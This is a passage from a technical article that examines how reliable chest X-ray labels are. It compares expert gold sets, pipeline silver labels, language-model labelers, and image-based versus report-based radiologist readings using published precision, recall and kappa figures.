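| Total | 103 | 77 |

By this count, the model was clearly wrong in only 30 of the 103 disagreements about whether a sentence is a comparison. Most of the others were inconsistencies, where the gold set labels similar wording differently in different reports and the sentence does not explicitly refer to an earlier exam. For example, the gold set labels "Bibasilar linear atelectasis is also noted" as a comparison, for no reason visible in the sentence. But the annotators had the previous report, and if it did not mention atelectasis, they may have concluded that the finding was new. The gold label would then be right, but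 a labeler that reads one sentence at a time could not reproduce it.

Some gold labels are wrong. The sentence "The extent of the pre-existing pleural effusion is constant" is labelled as not being a comparison, although it obviously is one. Another sentence, which ends with "this change could reflect pneumonia", is labelled as a comparison, although "change" there seems to mean only an abnormality.

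Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators skipped some changes because the earlier report did not mention the finding. Only one annotator searched the many sentences in which the pipeline had found no comparison, so a simpler explanation may be that this person overlooked the changes.

Fifteen wrong labels in 1,975 sentences is 0.8%, but this is a minimum because Wang and colleagues did not review the 1,872 sentences on which the model and the gold set agreed about whether there was a comparison. Both may have been wrong about some of those sentences.

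The reviewers were evaluating their own labelling method, and they used the model's explanations to help sort the errors. Some of their decisions seem to favour the model. For a report of increased lung volumes, the gold label was "low lung volumes, improved", while the model's output was emphysema and "worsened". Wang and colleagues counted this as an inconsistency, but it looks like a model error.

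The gold set also has no comparison labels for tubes and other support devices that have moved. Such movements made up 18% of the changes when Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to label the follow-up reports in MIMIC-CXR.

### Independent readers and majority votes

*Ran Score* avoided anchoring by having six radiologists label each report for 21 findings without seeing a model's output. No senior reader settled disagreements. Language models helped only to choose the 21 findings, using 3,000 other reports. The radiologists also labeled 150 reports from hospitals in China.

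This is feasible for reports. Reading 450 reports six times each, or 2,700 readings in total, would take about 30 hours at the 40 seconds per report that Fink and colleagues measured. With 21 labels instead of 14, it might take 45 hours.

But a small random sample contains few rare findings, no matter how many radiologists read it. The published scores for the original prompt imply that only four of the 300 Boston reports described a fracture and only seven a pneumothorax, so the model's initial recall of 50% for fracture means it found two of the four.

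The reference labels may also have changed while the developers were improving their prompt. They used the 300 Boston reports for this work and published the prompt's accuracy, precision and recall before and after. These figures can be used to calculate how many reports the reference labels counted as positive. For "mediastinal other" (abnormalities in the central chest that fit no other category), the original prompt's accuracy of 94.7% means 16 errors in 300 reports. Given the published precision of 22% and recall of 67%, the only count that fits is six positive reports. The same calculation for the improved prompt gives 19. For "pleural other", the count falls from ten to six.

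If both rounds used the same reports and the same reference, these numbers should not change. Perhaps the radiologists corrected some labels while analysing the model's errors, but *Ran Score* says that only the original vote determined the reference and mentions no such corrections. If the model's answers did prompt changes to the labels, those changes may have reintroduced anchoring. The developers acknowledge that they may have overestimated the prompt's performance because they tuned and tested it on the same 300 reports.

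Independent voting also works for images, but it takes more time. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) lists *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (2019) in its catalogue of imaging datasets. The entry describes a test set in which the gold label is the majority vote of five annotators, chosen at random from eight. The other three did not influence the gold labels, so comparing their answers with those labels gives a fair measure of human performance. Eight readings of 500 images would take about 200 hours at 20 images an hour, the speed observed in the large re-reading project described earlier.

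### Radiologists judging suggested labels

For REVEAL-CXR, Wei and colleagues used two language models to suggest labels. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from 13,735 reports, and a smaller model assigned them to 12 categories. The 17 radiologists saw the X-rays and suggested labels but not the reports. They could choose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", and add a comment. They used "Agree Mostly" and "Disagree" inconsistently, so Wei and colleagues combined the two.

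In 619 of the 1,000 studies, most of the radiologists did not fully accept the suggested labels. A radiologist might reject a list because GPT-4o misread the report, because the second model chose the wrong category, or because the radiologist saw something different in the image from the colleague who wrote the report. One missing label was also enough for a rejection. Because the votes mix model errors with disagreements about the image, they do not give the language models' error rate.

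Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.622 for the radiologists' votes and call this substantial agreement. The figure is misleading because here too each radiologist's own vote counts towards the majority of three. If all three voted by coin toss, each would be outvoted only when both colleagues got the opposite result. That happens a quarter of the time, so each would match the majority in 75% of studies. Agreement expected by chance is 50%, so kappa would be 0.5 even though the votes were random. On the same assumptions, a kappa of 0.622 against the majority corresponds to only about 0.25 between one radiologist and another.

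The radiologists often rejected the suggested lists, so they did not simply accept what they were shown. Anchoring could still have affected the lists they accepted, especially when a finding was faint. Wei and colleagues argue that the suggestions should not reduce accuracy because three radiologists verify each study. Three readers protect against one reader's carelessness, but less well against anchoring, because all three saw the same suggestions. The suggestions can also help by reminding a radiologist of a finding that would otherwise go unmentioned.

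The final 200 studies all come from the 381 with accepted labels, so the benchmark's labels are the language models' uncorrected suggestions. Wei and colleagues point out that difficult cases are especially useful for testing models, but using only accepted labels removes many of the cases that divided the radiologists. To compensate, they kept all 123 accepted studies with less common findings and added the 77 remaining studies with the most labels. The benchmark therefore has many studies with less common or multiple findings, but its labels are probably clearer than those of an average abnormal X-ray.

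This selection is also labour-intensive. The radiologists made 3,000 assessments, 15 for every study in the final benchmark. Half of the 200 studies remain unpublished so that RSNA can test models on images that were not in their training data. Wei and colleagues sampled only studies with at least one suggested abnormality, so none of the 200 is a normal X-ray and the benchmark cannot measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy patient.

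## How far silver labels agree with expert labels of the same reports

Chest ImaGenome's silver set has an F1 of 0.939 for findings and 0.796 for changes since the previous exam when scored against the dataset's own gold set. Wu and colleagues calculated these figures both at the sentence level, counting every sentence separately, and at the report level, merging repeated statements about the same location and finding and keeping the last one. They consider the report-level figures more suitable for most uses.

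| Relations compared | Gold relations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, by sentence | 21,593 | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.939 |
| Findings, by report | 16,569 | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Changes, by sentence | 5,154 | 0.831 | 0.590 | 0.690 |
| Changes, by report | 3,993 | 0.832 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Changes, ignoring which finding changed, by sentence | 1,787 | 0.856 | 0.663 | 0.747 |
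| Changes, ignoring which finding changed, by report | 1,374 | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.823 |

The average gold report has 33 object-attribute relations, so the report-level figures imply about two false relations and two missing ones per report. The errors probably cluster in a few misread sentences, so a few reports may have a lot of errors while many others have none.

The F1 of 0.939 also covers easy labels. A relation such as "right lung: no pneumothorax" counts as much as "right lung: pneumonia", and so do the general labels "normal" and "abnormal". The F1 for a difficult finding could therefore be much lower. The paper and the public web page give no F1 for any single finding. Wu and colleagues put those results in a file that only credentialed users can download from PhysioNet, the repository that hosts the dataset.

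Changes are harder for the pipeline. At report level, it misses 24% of the changes in the gold set, and 17% of the changes it records are wrong. Ignoring which finding changed raises the F1 only from 0.796 to 0.823. This suggests that the pipeline rarely gets only the name of the finding wrong, and that it more often misses the change or gets its location or direction wrong.

Recall for changes is much lower by sentence (0.590) than by report (0.762), although the published figures imply about 3,040 correct relations at both levels. Recall is higher by report because merging the repeats removed 1,161 relations from the gold set and almost none of the pipeline's correct ones. The pipeline therefore seems to have recorded each repeated change only once. This hardly matters to someone who needs one label per exam, but anyone using the labels for individual sentences can expect about four in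 ten changes to be missing.

### Errors by location and side

Wu and colleagues also give an F1 for each location, at report level. This is a selection:

| Location | Gold relations | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trachea (windpipe) | 57 | 0.983 |
| Outline of the heart | 633 | 0.966 |
| Aortic arch | 144 | 0.965 |
| Right lung | 1,436 | 0.937 |
| Left lung | 1,453 | 0.933 |
| Right middle lung zone | 169 | 0.830 |
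| Spine | 132 | 0.824 |
| Left upper lung zone | 83 | 0.811 |
| Left clavicle (collarbone) | 67 | 0.642 |
| Right clavicle | 71 | 0.615 |

One location, the junction between a large vein and the right atrium of the heart, has a perfect score, but the gold set has only five relations for it.

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the false positives to the pipeline assigning findings to the wrong side of the body. The pipeline misses the side when the radiologist named it in an earlier sentence, as in the invented report with the right-sided consolidation.

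The scores by location mostly fit this explanation. The trachea, heart and aortic arch have no left and right versions, and all three score above 0.96. The spine has no left and right versions either but scores only 0.824, while the hilar structures, where the large vessels and airways enter each lung, come in pairs and score 0.934 and 0.944. The three weakest bones in the list may therefore score low for a separate reason. Radiologists often cover the bones with a general phrase such as "no acute osseous abnormality" without specifying which bones they mean, and the pipeline and the annotators may have interpreted such phrases differently.

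How much the side matters depends on the benchmark. When only the right lung has consolidation, a false label for the left lung makes the stored answer wrong if the question is about the left lung, but not if the question is whether there is consolidation anywhere in the image.

Some of the missed changes were unavoidable, because the annotators had the previous report and the pipeline did not.

### Recognising that something has changed

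Wang and colleagues found the errors in the gold set during a larger comparison between Chest ImaGenome's silver labels and five open language models. MedGemma-27B and MedResearcher-R1-32B are adapted to medicine, while Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B are general-purpose. The number before "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. A smaller test added Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from Google.

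Each model received the same 1,975 sentences from the second-exam reports, one at a time. If it identified a comparison with an earlier image, it then selected the finding from a list of 50 terms, followed by the direction of change. A model that missed a comparison therefore also lost the point for the direction of change.

| Source of labels | Precision, spotting a change (%) | Recall, spotting a change (%) | F1, spotting a change (%) | F1, direction of change (%) |
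|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome silver | 98.5 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 78.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 92.7 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 83.7 |
| MedResearcher-R1-32B | 95.4 | 86.0 | 90.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.1 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 91.4 | 96.8 | 94.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.4 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 90.0 |

All the language models identify changes better than the silver labels do, because they miss fewer of them. The percentages imply that the test set has about 650 comparison sentences. The silver labels miss nearly 190 of these and produce only about seven false positives, while Llama3.3-70B misses about 20.

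The silver precision of 98.5% is probably too high because of how Wang and colleagues chose the sentences. They took all the comparison sentences from the gold set and added sentences without a comparison from the silver annotations of the same reports. If they picked the added sentences by their silver label, the silver labels were bound to be right about them, because a sentence that the pipeline had wrongly marked as a comparison would not have been eligible.

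Wu and colleagues' sentence-level precision of 85.6% gives a rough lower limit, because it also requires the right location and direction. With that precision and the same recall, the silver F1 would be 77.7% instead of 82.7%. The recall of 71.2% does not have this problem, because the comparison sentences came from the gold set.

The same choice of sentences makes the test easier for the language models by leaving out some sentences whose wording misled the pipeline and might have misled the models too. But it also penalises the models when both the pipeline and the annotators overlooked a comparison. The test treats such a sentence as a non-comparison, so a model that correctly recognises the change is marked wrong and the silver label is marked correct.

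The improvement over the silver labels is smaller for the direction of change, where the best open model has an F1 of 83.8%, compared with 78.5% for the silver labels. This improvement is statistically significant for MedGemma and both Qwen models, but not for the other two open models. Llama3.3-70B is the best at detecting changes, but it is only slightly better than the silver labels at identifying the direction of change.

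Deterioration is the hardest category for the silver labels, with an F1 of 72.5%, compared with 76.6% for improvement and 82.1% for no change. Qwen2.5-32B is much better on improvement (87.1%) but no better on deterioration (72.2%). It tends to label ambiguous cases "no change", and it sometimes doesn't label a new finding as a worsening. Its results range from 91.8% for pleural effusion to 63.9% for pneumonia. Wang and colleagues think the wording of the change matters more than the disease. Some findings also have only a few examples.

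The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues' prompt for Qwen2.5-32B lists eight words that signal a comparison, such as "stable" and "again". In a test of other versions, a prompt with four such words reduced the F1 for spotting changes from 91.8% to 76.6%, below the silver labels' score. Anyone who replaces a rule-based labeler with a language model therefore has to check the labels produced with their particular prompt against expert labels.

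Gemini 3 Flash has by far the best score for direction, at 90.0%, but Wang and colleagues warn that it often infers more than the sentence states. The annotators had read the previous report, so a model that correctly guesses what that report contained gets credit. Such inference may help a model match the gold labels, but it is risky in a labeler meant to record what the radiologist wrote. The five open models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

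### Uncertain findings

Chest ImaGenome has no gold labels for doubt, so other datasets are needed to measure how well labelers recognise it. BRAX contains 24,959 chest X-ray studies from a hospital in São Paulo. In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022) adapted the CheXpert labeler to Portuguese and combined it with a translated version of NegEx, an older tool that looks for words of negation and doubt. Two radiologists then reviewed the labels for 1,000 randomly chosen reports and corrected them where necessary.

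The table gives separate F1 scores for recognising that a report mentions a finding, rules it out, or expresses doubt about it. A dash means there is no score.

| Finding | Mentioned | Ruled out | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.987 | 0.600 | – |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.907 |
| Lung opacity | 0.933 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Atelectasis | 0.931 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
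| Pleural effusion | 0.925 | 0.992 | 0.308 |
| Fracture | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| Pneumonia | 0.762 | – | 0.800 |

The labeler is good at detecting that a report mentions a finding, though it is weakest on pneumonia among the 14 categories. It is much less reliable at detecting when a report expresses uncertainty about a finding. For lung opacity, the published precision and recall are consistent with 17 "uncertain" labels, two of them correct. For pleural effusion, they are consistent with the labeler correctly labeling two of ten uncertain cases.

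With counts this small, a few more reports could substantially change the scores, including the good ones. Pneumothorax appears in only about 0.5% of the BRAX images, so its perfect score probably depends on a handful of cases.

The published BRAX labels also differ from those the radiologists checked. The scores for uncertain cardiomegaly imply that the labeler marked at least 46 of the 1,000 reports as uncertain, but the released dataset has no uncertain cardiomegaly labels among its 40,967 images and only 38 uncertain labels across all findings. Reis and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps they converted most of the uncertain labels before release, in which case the F1 scores do not fully describe the labels that users download.

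Language models also do poorly on uncertain findings. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) tests labelers on 200 NIH reports, giving credit only when a labeler assigns the right status and quotes supporting text. The project's own 3-billion-parameter model met this standard for 81.1% of the findings that experts had marked as present, but for only 12.5% of the uncertain ones. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B met it for 11.1% of the uncertain ones.

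### From CheXpert to language models

Most comparisons of labelers for MIMIC-CXR use the same 687 reports, which radiologists labeled for the 14 CheXpert categories. Wang and colleagues cite F1 scores for the CheXpert labeler that range from 46.2% to 97.3% depending on the finding. An average over the categories can therefore be fairly high even if the labels for one finding are very unreliable.

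Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) used Chest ImaGenome's gold set instead for *Is Open-Source There Yet?*, an early test of large language models. They combined the gold labels for each report and scored several labelers on four findings in 450 reports. GPT-4 had a micro F1 of 0.984 when its prompt included two example reports, compared with 0.959 for CheXbert and 0.931 for the CheXpert labeler.

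These figures are closer to accuracy than to the usual F1. Without examples, Llama2-70B had a micro F1 of 0.972, but its best score for any single finding was 0.956. A micro F1 pooled over positive findings alone cannot exceed the best single-finding score, so the calculation must also have counted correct "no" labels, which are much more common. The labelers differ more on single findings. For pneumonia, GPT-4 scored 0.882, CheXbert 0.759 and the CheXpert labeler 0.632.

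All of these models are now old, but the study was an early sign that a general-purpose model could outperform specialised labelers without training on radiology reports. Later results are more mixed, partly because researchers have often tested much smaller models that a hospital can run itself.

In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (2025), Abdullah and Kim compared a fine-tuned version of Qwen1.5 with CheXbert and the CheXpert labeler on the 687 reports. They call their model GPT-based, but it has only half a billion parameters, so the result is little evidence of how the large commercial GPT models would perform.

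| Labeler | Average F1, all certainty levels | Average F1, positive and negative only |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.9047 | 0.8733 |
| Abdullah and Kim's model | 0.9014 | 0.8708 |
| CheXpert | 0.8864 | 0.8525 |

The new model is significantly better than the CheXpert labeler and statistically indistinguishable from CheXbert. All three labelers score higher when the average includes every certainty level, even though uncertain findings are usually the hardest to label. This is probably because that average also includes findings the report does not mention, which are common and easy to label.

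*ChestPheNoT* adds two sets of reports that experts labeled by other rules. The first column below covers 685 of the 687 reports. The other two cover 350 MIMIC-CXR reports and the 200 NIH reports, which experts labeled with the MAPLEZ project's categories. The scores are F1, in percent, for findings that are present.

| Labeler | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert categories | MIMIC-CXR, MAPLEZ categories | NIH, MAPLEZ categories |
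|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| ChestPheNoT, 3 billion parameters | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| NegBio | 84.4 | 71.1 | – |
| CheXpert | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one example in the prompt | 72.4 | 72.3 | 71.1 |

CheXbert drops from 88.1% to 80.1% between the first two columns, and the CheXpert labeler drops by more than 12 points. Both sets of reports come from the same hospital and share 62 reports, so an unfamiliar writing style is unlikely to be the cause. The main difference is the experts' labeling rules, such as which findings count as a lung opacity. CheXbert learned the CheXpert rules from its training data and scores highest when the experts follow them too.

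The effect is even larger for the status of a finding (present, absent or uncertain). CheXbert's average F1 for status is 94.8% when the experts use the CheXpert categories. With the MAPLEZ categories, it falls to 66.9% on the MIMIC-CXR reports and 56.9% on the NIH reports.

Some of the apparent labeler error in these tests is therefore disagreement about definitions. A labeler's accuracy score applies only to the set of rules it was tested against, so a benchmark builder who defines pneumonia or lung opacity differently needs a new check against experts.

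Task-specific training can make up for much of a small language model's disadvantage in size. The trained 3-billion-parameter model beats two prompted models with 70 and 72 billion parameters at detecting findings in the first and third sets, and trails them by about one point in the second. A model of the same size and family without this training reaches only 54% to 59%. The large models received only one example and no task-specific training, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

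### Why agreement among language models is not accuracy

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers can compare several language models with each other instead. While preparing their expanded label sets for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, Prabhu and colleagues gave 1,000 reports to seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair.

About 98% of the possible labels were findings that no model had marked as present, so raw agreement would have been meaningless. The average kappa was about 0.83. With labels this rare, that means two models that each mark 100 findings have roughly 83 in common. When Prabhu and colleagues grouped related labels, kappa rose to 0.87.

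Much of the disagreement was about names. One model would label a finding "effusion" and another "pleural effusion", or they would use different terms for a lung nodule. An evaluator who counted these cases as errors would underestimate the models. Agreement was lowest for "other findings", a free-text field for anything outside the list. Its kappa across all seven models was 0.56, compared with 0.79 to 0.98 for the main groups of findings.

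High agreement shows that the results are reproducible, but not that they are correct. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 yes-or-no labels wrong. Both are 90% accurate, but they agree on all 100 labels if they make the same 10 mistakes and on only 80 if none of their mistakes overlap.

Disagreement is more informative. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. It could be much higher, because both models may also be wrong when they agree.

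Language models can make the same mistakes because they are trained on similar text and, in this test, were all given the same instructions, which were to label each finding as present or absent. Neither label fits a report that says "pneumonia cannot be excluded". If the instructions lead all seven models to answer "present", the vote is unanimous, but an expert who can choose "uncertain" would disagree. A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the models share, and a single model's label may be correct even when the other six disagree with it.

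Prabhu and colleagues state that their comparison establishes neither precision nor recall, because they had no expert labels, and that shared errors can go unnoticed. They chose Gemini 3 Flash for the full datasets because it tended to extract more findings than the other models, but they could not determine how many of the additional findings were in the reports.

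## How far report labels agree with expert readings of the image

A label can match the report and still differ from what an expert sees in the image. Suppose a patient with an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) falls and has an X-ray to check for a broken rib. The radiologist sees that the heart looks the same as last year and writes only "No rib fracture." A perfect labeler marks fracture as absent and leaves cardiomegaly blank. If a benchmark builder turns that blank into a "no", the benchmark's label for cardiomegaly is wrong, even though neither the radiologist nor the labeler made a mistake.

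The report can also contain more than the image shows, because the radiologist knew the patient's history and may have had a side view or an earlier X-ray on which the finding was easier to see.

### Labeling images and reports separately

To measure this gap, Fytas and colleagues had two consultant radiologists label 650 examinations from the image and, separately, from the report. The examinations were made at Cambridge University Hospitals between 2019 and 2021 and included both normal and abnormal X-rays. For the image labels, the consultants saw one frontal image per examination, without the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. They labeled the reports without seeing the images.

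The team then labeled 735 examinations from MIMIC-CXR in a similar way, treating the findings and the impression of each report as separate texts. No senior radiologist reviewed these images. For the main comparison, an image counted as positive if either reader marked it positive.

Experts labeled the reports, so these comparisons contain no software errors and isolate the gap between report and image. The study does not test silver labels, which can add extraction errors.

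Only four findings had enough positive cases for the main analysis. The table gives the weighted kappa for the Cambridge examinations. The last column has a range because there were two report readers.

| Finding | Between the two image readers | Between the two report readers | Between image and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
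| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.43 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 to 0.56 |

The radiologists agreed closely on what the reports meant but much less on what the images showed. For atelectasis and lung opacity, the final image labels match the report labels about as well as the two image readers match each other, or better, so much of the gap between image and report labels may be ordinary disagreement between readers. For consolidation, the image and report labels agree poorly, even though the image readers agreed moderately with each other and the report readers almost perfectly.

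The atelectasis result depends heavily on one person. One image reader marked atelectasis in 44 images and the other in 165. The final labels have the same counts as the second reader's, including 37 uncertain cases, so the senior radiologist seems to have sided with that reader every time. If the senior radiologist had sided with the first reader, the images would have shown fewer cases of atelectasis than the reports, in which the two report readers found 58 and 68.

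Agreement was lower still on MIMIC-CXR. Between the image labels and labels from the findings section, kappa was 0.45 for pleural effusion, 0.21 for lung opacity, 0.17 for atelectasis and 0.08 for consolidation. The image readers often used uncertain labels, and kappa varies a lot with how these are treated. For atelectasis, it ranges from −0.05 to 0.36.

Some of this disagreement is probably about terminology. One MIMIC-CXR image reader marked lung opacity in 23 images and consolidation in 181, while the other marked lung opacity in 150 and consolidation in 40. They may well have seen the same pale areas and chosen different words. Chest ImaGenome's parent rule, which adds lung opacity wherever there is consolidation, would remove some of these differences.

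### What the reports leave out

Fytas and colleagues report that, across all the Cambridge abnormalities, 469 of 794 positive image labels (59%) were negative in the reports, and 245 of 618 positive report labels (40%) were negative in the images.

The 59% is probably a little too high because the total of 794 positive image labels includes 121 images labeled "No Finding". The report readers hardly ever used that label, so nearly all of the 121 count as disagreements. Without them, 673 positive labels remain across the 12 abnormality categories, and the share is between 52% and 54%.

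"Negative" in these figures usually means "not mentioned". One of the report readers found that only two of 650 reports explicitly ruled out atelectasis, while 590 did not mention it. Of the 165 images with atelectasis, 123 had a report without a positive label, and at least 121 of those reports did not mention atelectasis. The radiologists may have missed it or thought it too minor to include.

Consolidation was positive more often in the reports than in the image labels. Of the 148 reports with consolidation, 93 had image labels that were not positive for it. In many of these cases, a reader without the patient's history probably chose the broader term "lung opacity".

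The image labels include 248 uncertain findings, compared with 80 in the report labels. A radiologist who has the patient's history can more often decide whether a finding is present, and can leave a doubtful one out of the report, whereas the image readers had to give an answer for every category.

### Findings and impression

The two main sections of a report can also produce different labels. When the same radiologist labeled both sections of the MIMIC-CXR reports, kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.20 for atelectasis, 0.33 for pleural effusion, 0.38 for lung opacity and 0.45 for consolidation. Fytas and colleagues report an average of 0.31 in their text, but these four values average 0.34.

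Omission probably explains much of this too. The findings sections mention cardiomegaly as present in 188 of the 735 examinations, and the impressions in only 101. For atelectasis, the numbers are 179 and 98. Pneumonia is mentioned as present more often in the impressions (54) than in the findings (36), which makes sense because radiologists usually name a diagnosis in the impression.

Johnson and colleagues produced the silver labels that come with MIMIC-CXR by running the labelers on the impression whenever there was one. For all four main findings, the image labels agree less with the impression than with the findings section. For pleural effusion, kappa is 0.35 with the impression and 0.45 with the findings section. The Chest ImaGenome pipeline uses both sections, so its labels should omit fewer visible findings than MIMIC-CXR's.

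### Which model comes first

Fytas and colleagues also tested whether the choice of reference changes which model appears best. They used the AUROC to score 34 models on the Cambridge images against the image labels and against each report reader's labels, excluding uncertain labels. Ten of the models were vision-language models, which learn from images paired with reports. The team had fine-tuned these ten on about 13,000 other Cambridge X-rays, using labels that software had extracted from the reports.

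The table shows the rank correlation between the models' rankings under image labels and under report labels. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The ranges cover the two report readers in Cambridge and the two report sections in MIMIC-CXR. For MIMIC-CXR, the team fine-tuned the same ten models on that dataset's labels.

| Finding | All 34 models, Cambridge | Ten fine-tuned models, Cambridge | Ten fine-tuned models, MIMIC-CXR |
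|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.80 to 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| Consolidation | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.55 to 0.63 | −0.04 to 0.00 |
| Lung opacity | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.32 to 0.36 |

The ranking of all 34 models is fairly stable, partly because some are much worse than others under any reference. Among the ten fine-tuned models, which include several of the best, the two rankings for atelectasis are nearly uncorrelated.

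The top-ranked model can also change depending on whether the labels come from reports or images. For atelectasis, a fine-tuned GLoRIA model ranked first under both report readers' labels but ninth under the image labels. For consolidation, the model that ranked first under the image labels ranked 13th under the report labels.

These falls in rank reflect small differences in score. Against the image labels for atelectasis, the top model had an AUROC of 0.77 and GLoRIA, in ninth place, had 0.73, with overlapping confidence intervals. The low correlations for pleural effusion on MIMIC-CXR probably have a similar cause, since all ten models scored between 0.92 and 0.94 against the image labels. When the team averaged the scores over the four findings, MRM came first on the Cambridge images under every reference.

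The consolidation result may reflect differences in training. The model that dropped to 13th was trained on Stanford's CheXpert data, with no extra training on Cambridge images. All the models that clearly beat it under the report labels had that extra training. They may have learned when Cambridge radiologists tend to write "consolidation", which would improve their agreement with Cambridge reports more than with the image labels.

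The choice of reference also affects the scores. For consolidation, the average AUROC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels, although most of the models were trained on labels from reports. Fytas and colleagues suggest that image labels give a more optimistic result for models that detect visible signs. Some report labels depend on the patient's history, which a model cannot recover from the X-ray.

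### Two audits of public labels

Other researchers have compared the published software labels with expert opinion, so their results reflect both extraction errors and differences between report and image. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The two radiologists agreed with the published label for 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR images, and for 49% and 50% of the CheXpert images.

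Agreement varied widely between labels. On MIMIC-CXR, the radiologists accepted 80% and 95% of the cardiomegaly labels but only 30% and 40% of the pneumothorax labels. They accepted even fewer of the "lung cancer" labels, 15% and 30%. However, Rafferty and Rajan had renamed this category from "lung lesion" for their audit, on a radiologist's advice, and many lesions are not cancer. Without this category, agreement on MIMIC-CXR would be 59% and 65%.

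Most of the disputed labels appear to be extraction errors. When Rafferty and Rajan checked the reports, the text supported the radiologist's correction in 61 of 71 disputed MIMIC-CXR cases and 64 of 70 disputed CheXpert cases. The audit is therefore better evidence about labelers than about reports. It was also unlikely to uncover many omissions, because 100 of the 120 images in each set were chosen because they had a positive label.

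The 20 "No Finding" images in each set give a rough idea of how often the labels miss a finding. The radiologists rejected this label for three or four of the MIMIC-CXR images and three or five of the CheXpert images, most often because they saw an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion.

The other audit, *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026), looked specifically for missed findings by comparing MIMIC-CXR's CheXpert and NegBio labels with radiologists' readings of 2,160 studies. The radiologists found cardiomegaly in 1,080 studies. The software labels caught 14 of these cases, and kappa was 0.011. Both labelers gave the same results. Agreement was better for pleural effusion (kappa 0.319) and atelectasis (kappa 0.120).

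Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues sorted the 1,066 missed cases by what had happened to them:

| Reason for the missing cardiomegaly label | Cases |
|---|---|
| The report explicitly ruled it out | 55 |
| The study had the label "No Finding" | 979 |
| The report described other abnormalities but not cardiomegaly | 32 |

They conclude that most of the disagreement comes from routine reporting practice, not extraction errors. That is plausible, but the 979 cases do not establish it. "No Finding" is a label assigned by software, usually from the impression alone. A report could receive it even if the findings section mentions a mildly enlarged heart, as long as the impression reads "no acute process". Someone would have to check the findings sections of those 979 reports to tell which ones omitted the abnormality and which mentioned it in text the software missed.

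The miss rate of almost 99% also does not apply to MIMIC-CXR as a whole. The team started with 14,200 examinations that radiologists had relabeled, took all those with cardiomegaly and matched them with a similar number without it. More than 92% of the selected examinations had the label "No Finding", and only 16 had a positive or uncertain software label for cardiomegaly. The original pool therefore seems to have contained very few examinations with reported cardiomegaly, so labels taken from the reports could identify few of the cases.

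For the same reason, the finding that 979 of 1,998 "No Finding" studies showed cardiomegaly is easy to misread. The matching made half of the sample positive. If the 1,080 cardiomegaly cases were all those in the pool of 14,200 examinations, only about 8% of the pool showed cardiomegaly.

The MIMIC-CXR labels from Fytas and colleagues show the opposite pattern. Cardiomegaly was labelled present in 188 findings sections, but the two image readers marked it in only 27 and 9 of the images. Differences in the images chosen may explain part of the contrast. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues used only posteroanterior views (taken from behind, usually with the patient standing), and their radiologists also had the side views and the report. The MIMIC-CXR set includes views taken from the front, which make the heart look larger, and readers who know this may hesitate to call a heart enlarged.

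Readers also seem to apply different thresholds for marking a finding. On the Cambridge images, one reader marked cardiomegaly 153 times and the other 21 times.

### How often image readers disagree

The same pattern appears outside Cambridge, in the CheXpert test set, which was read by five reference radiologists and three others for comparison. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, sorted the images by how the five reference radiologists had voted. The last column is calculated from their published percentages.

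| Finding | Split 3–2 | Split 4–1 | Unanimous | Positive images with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 142 | 196 | 162 | 6 of 151 |
| Lung opacity | 106 | 125 | 269 | 142 of 264 |
| Support devices | 50 | 105 | 345 | 158 of 261 |

A majority of the five radiologists labeled 151 images as cardiomegaly, but all five agreed on only about six of them. For 72 of the others, one changed vote would have reversed the label. Even for support devices, which are usually easy to see, about four in ten positive labels were not unanimous.

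The three additional radiologists matched the majority of the original five well only where those five had agreed. On cardiomegaly, they matched it in 98% of unanimous images but 66% of those with a 3–2 split, where guessing would have matched about half. A low score against this reference can therefore reflect ambiguous images rather than a poor reader.

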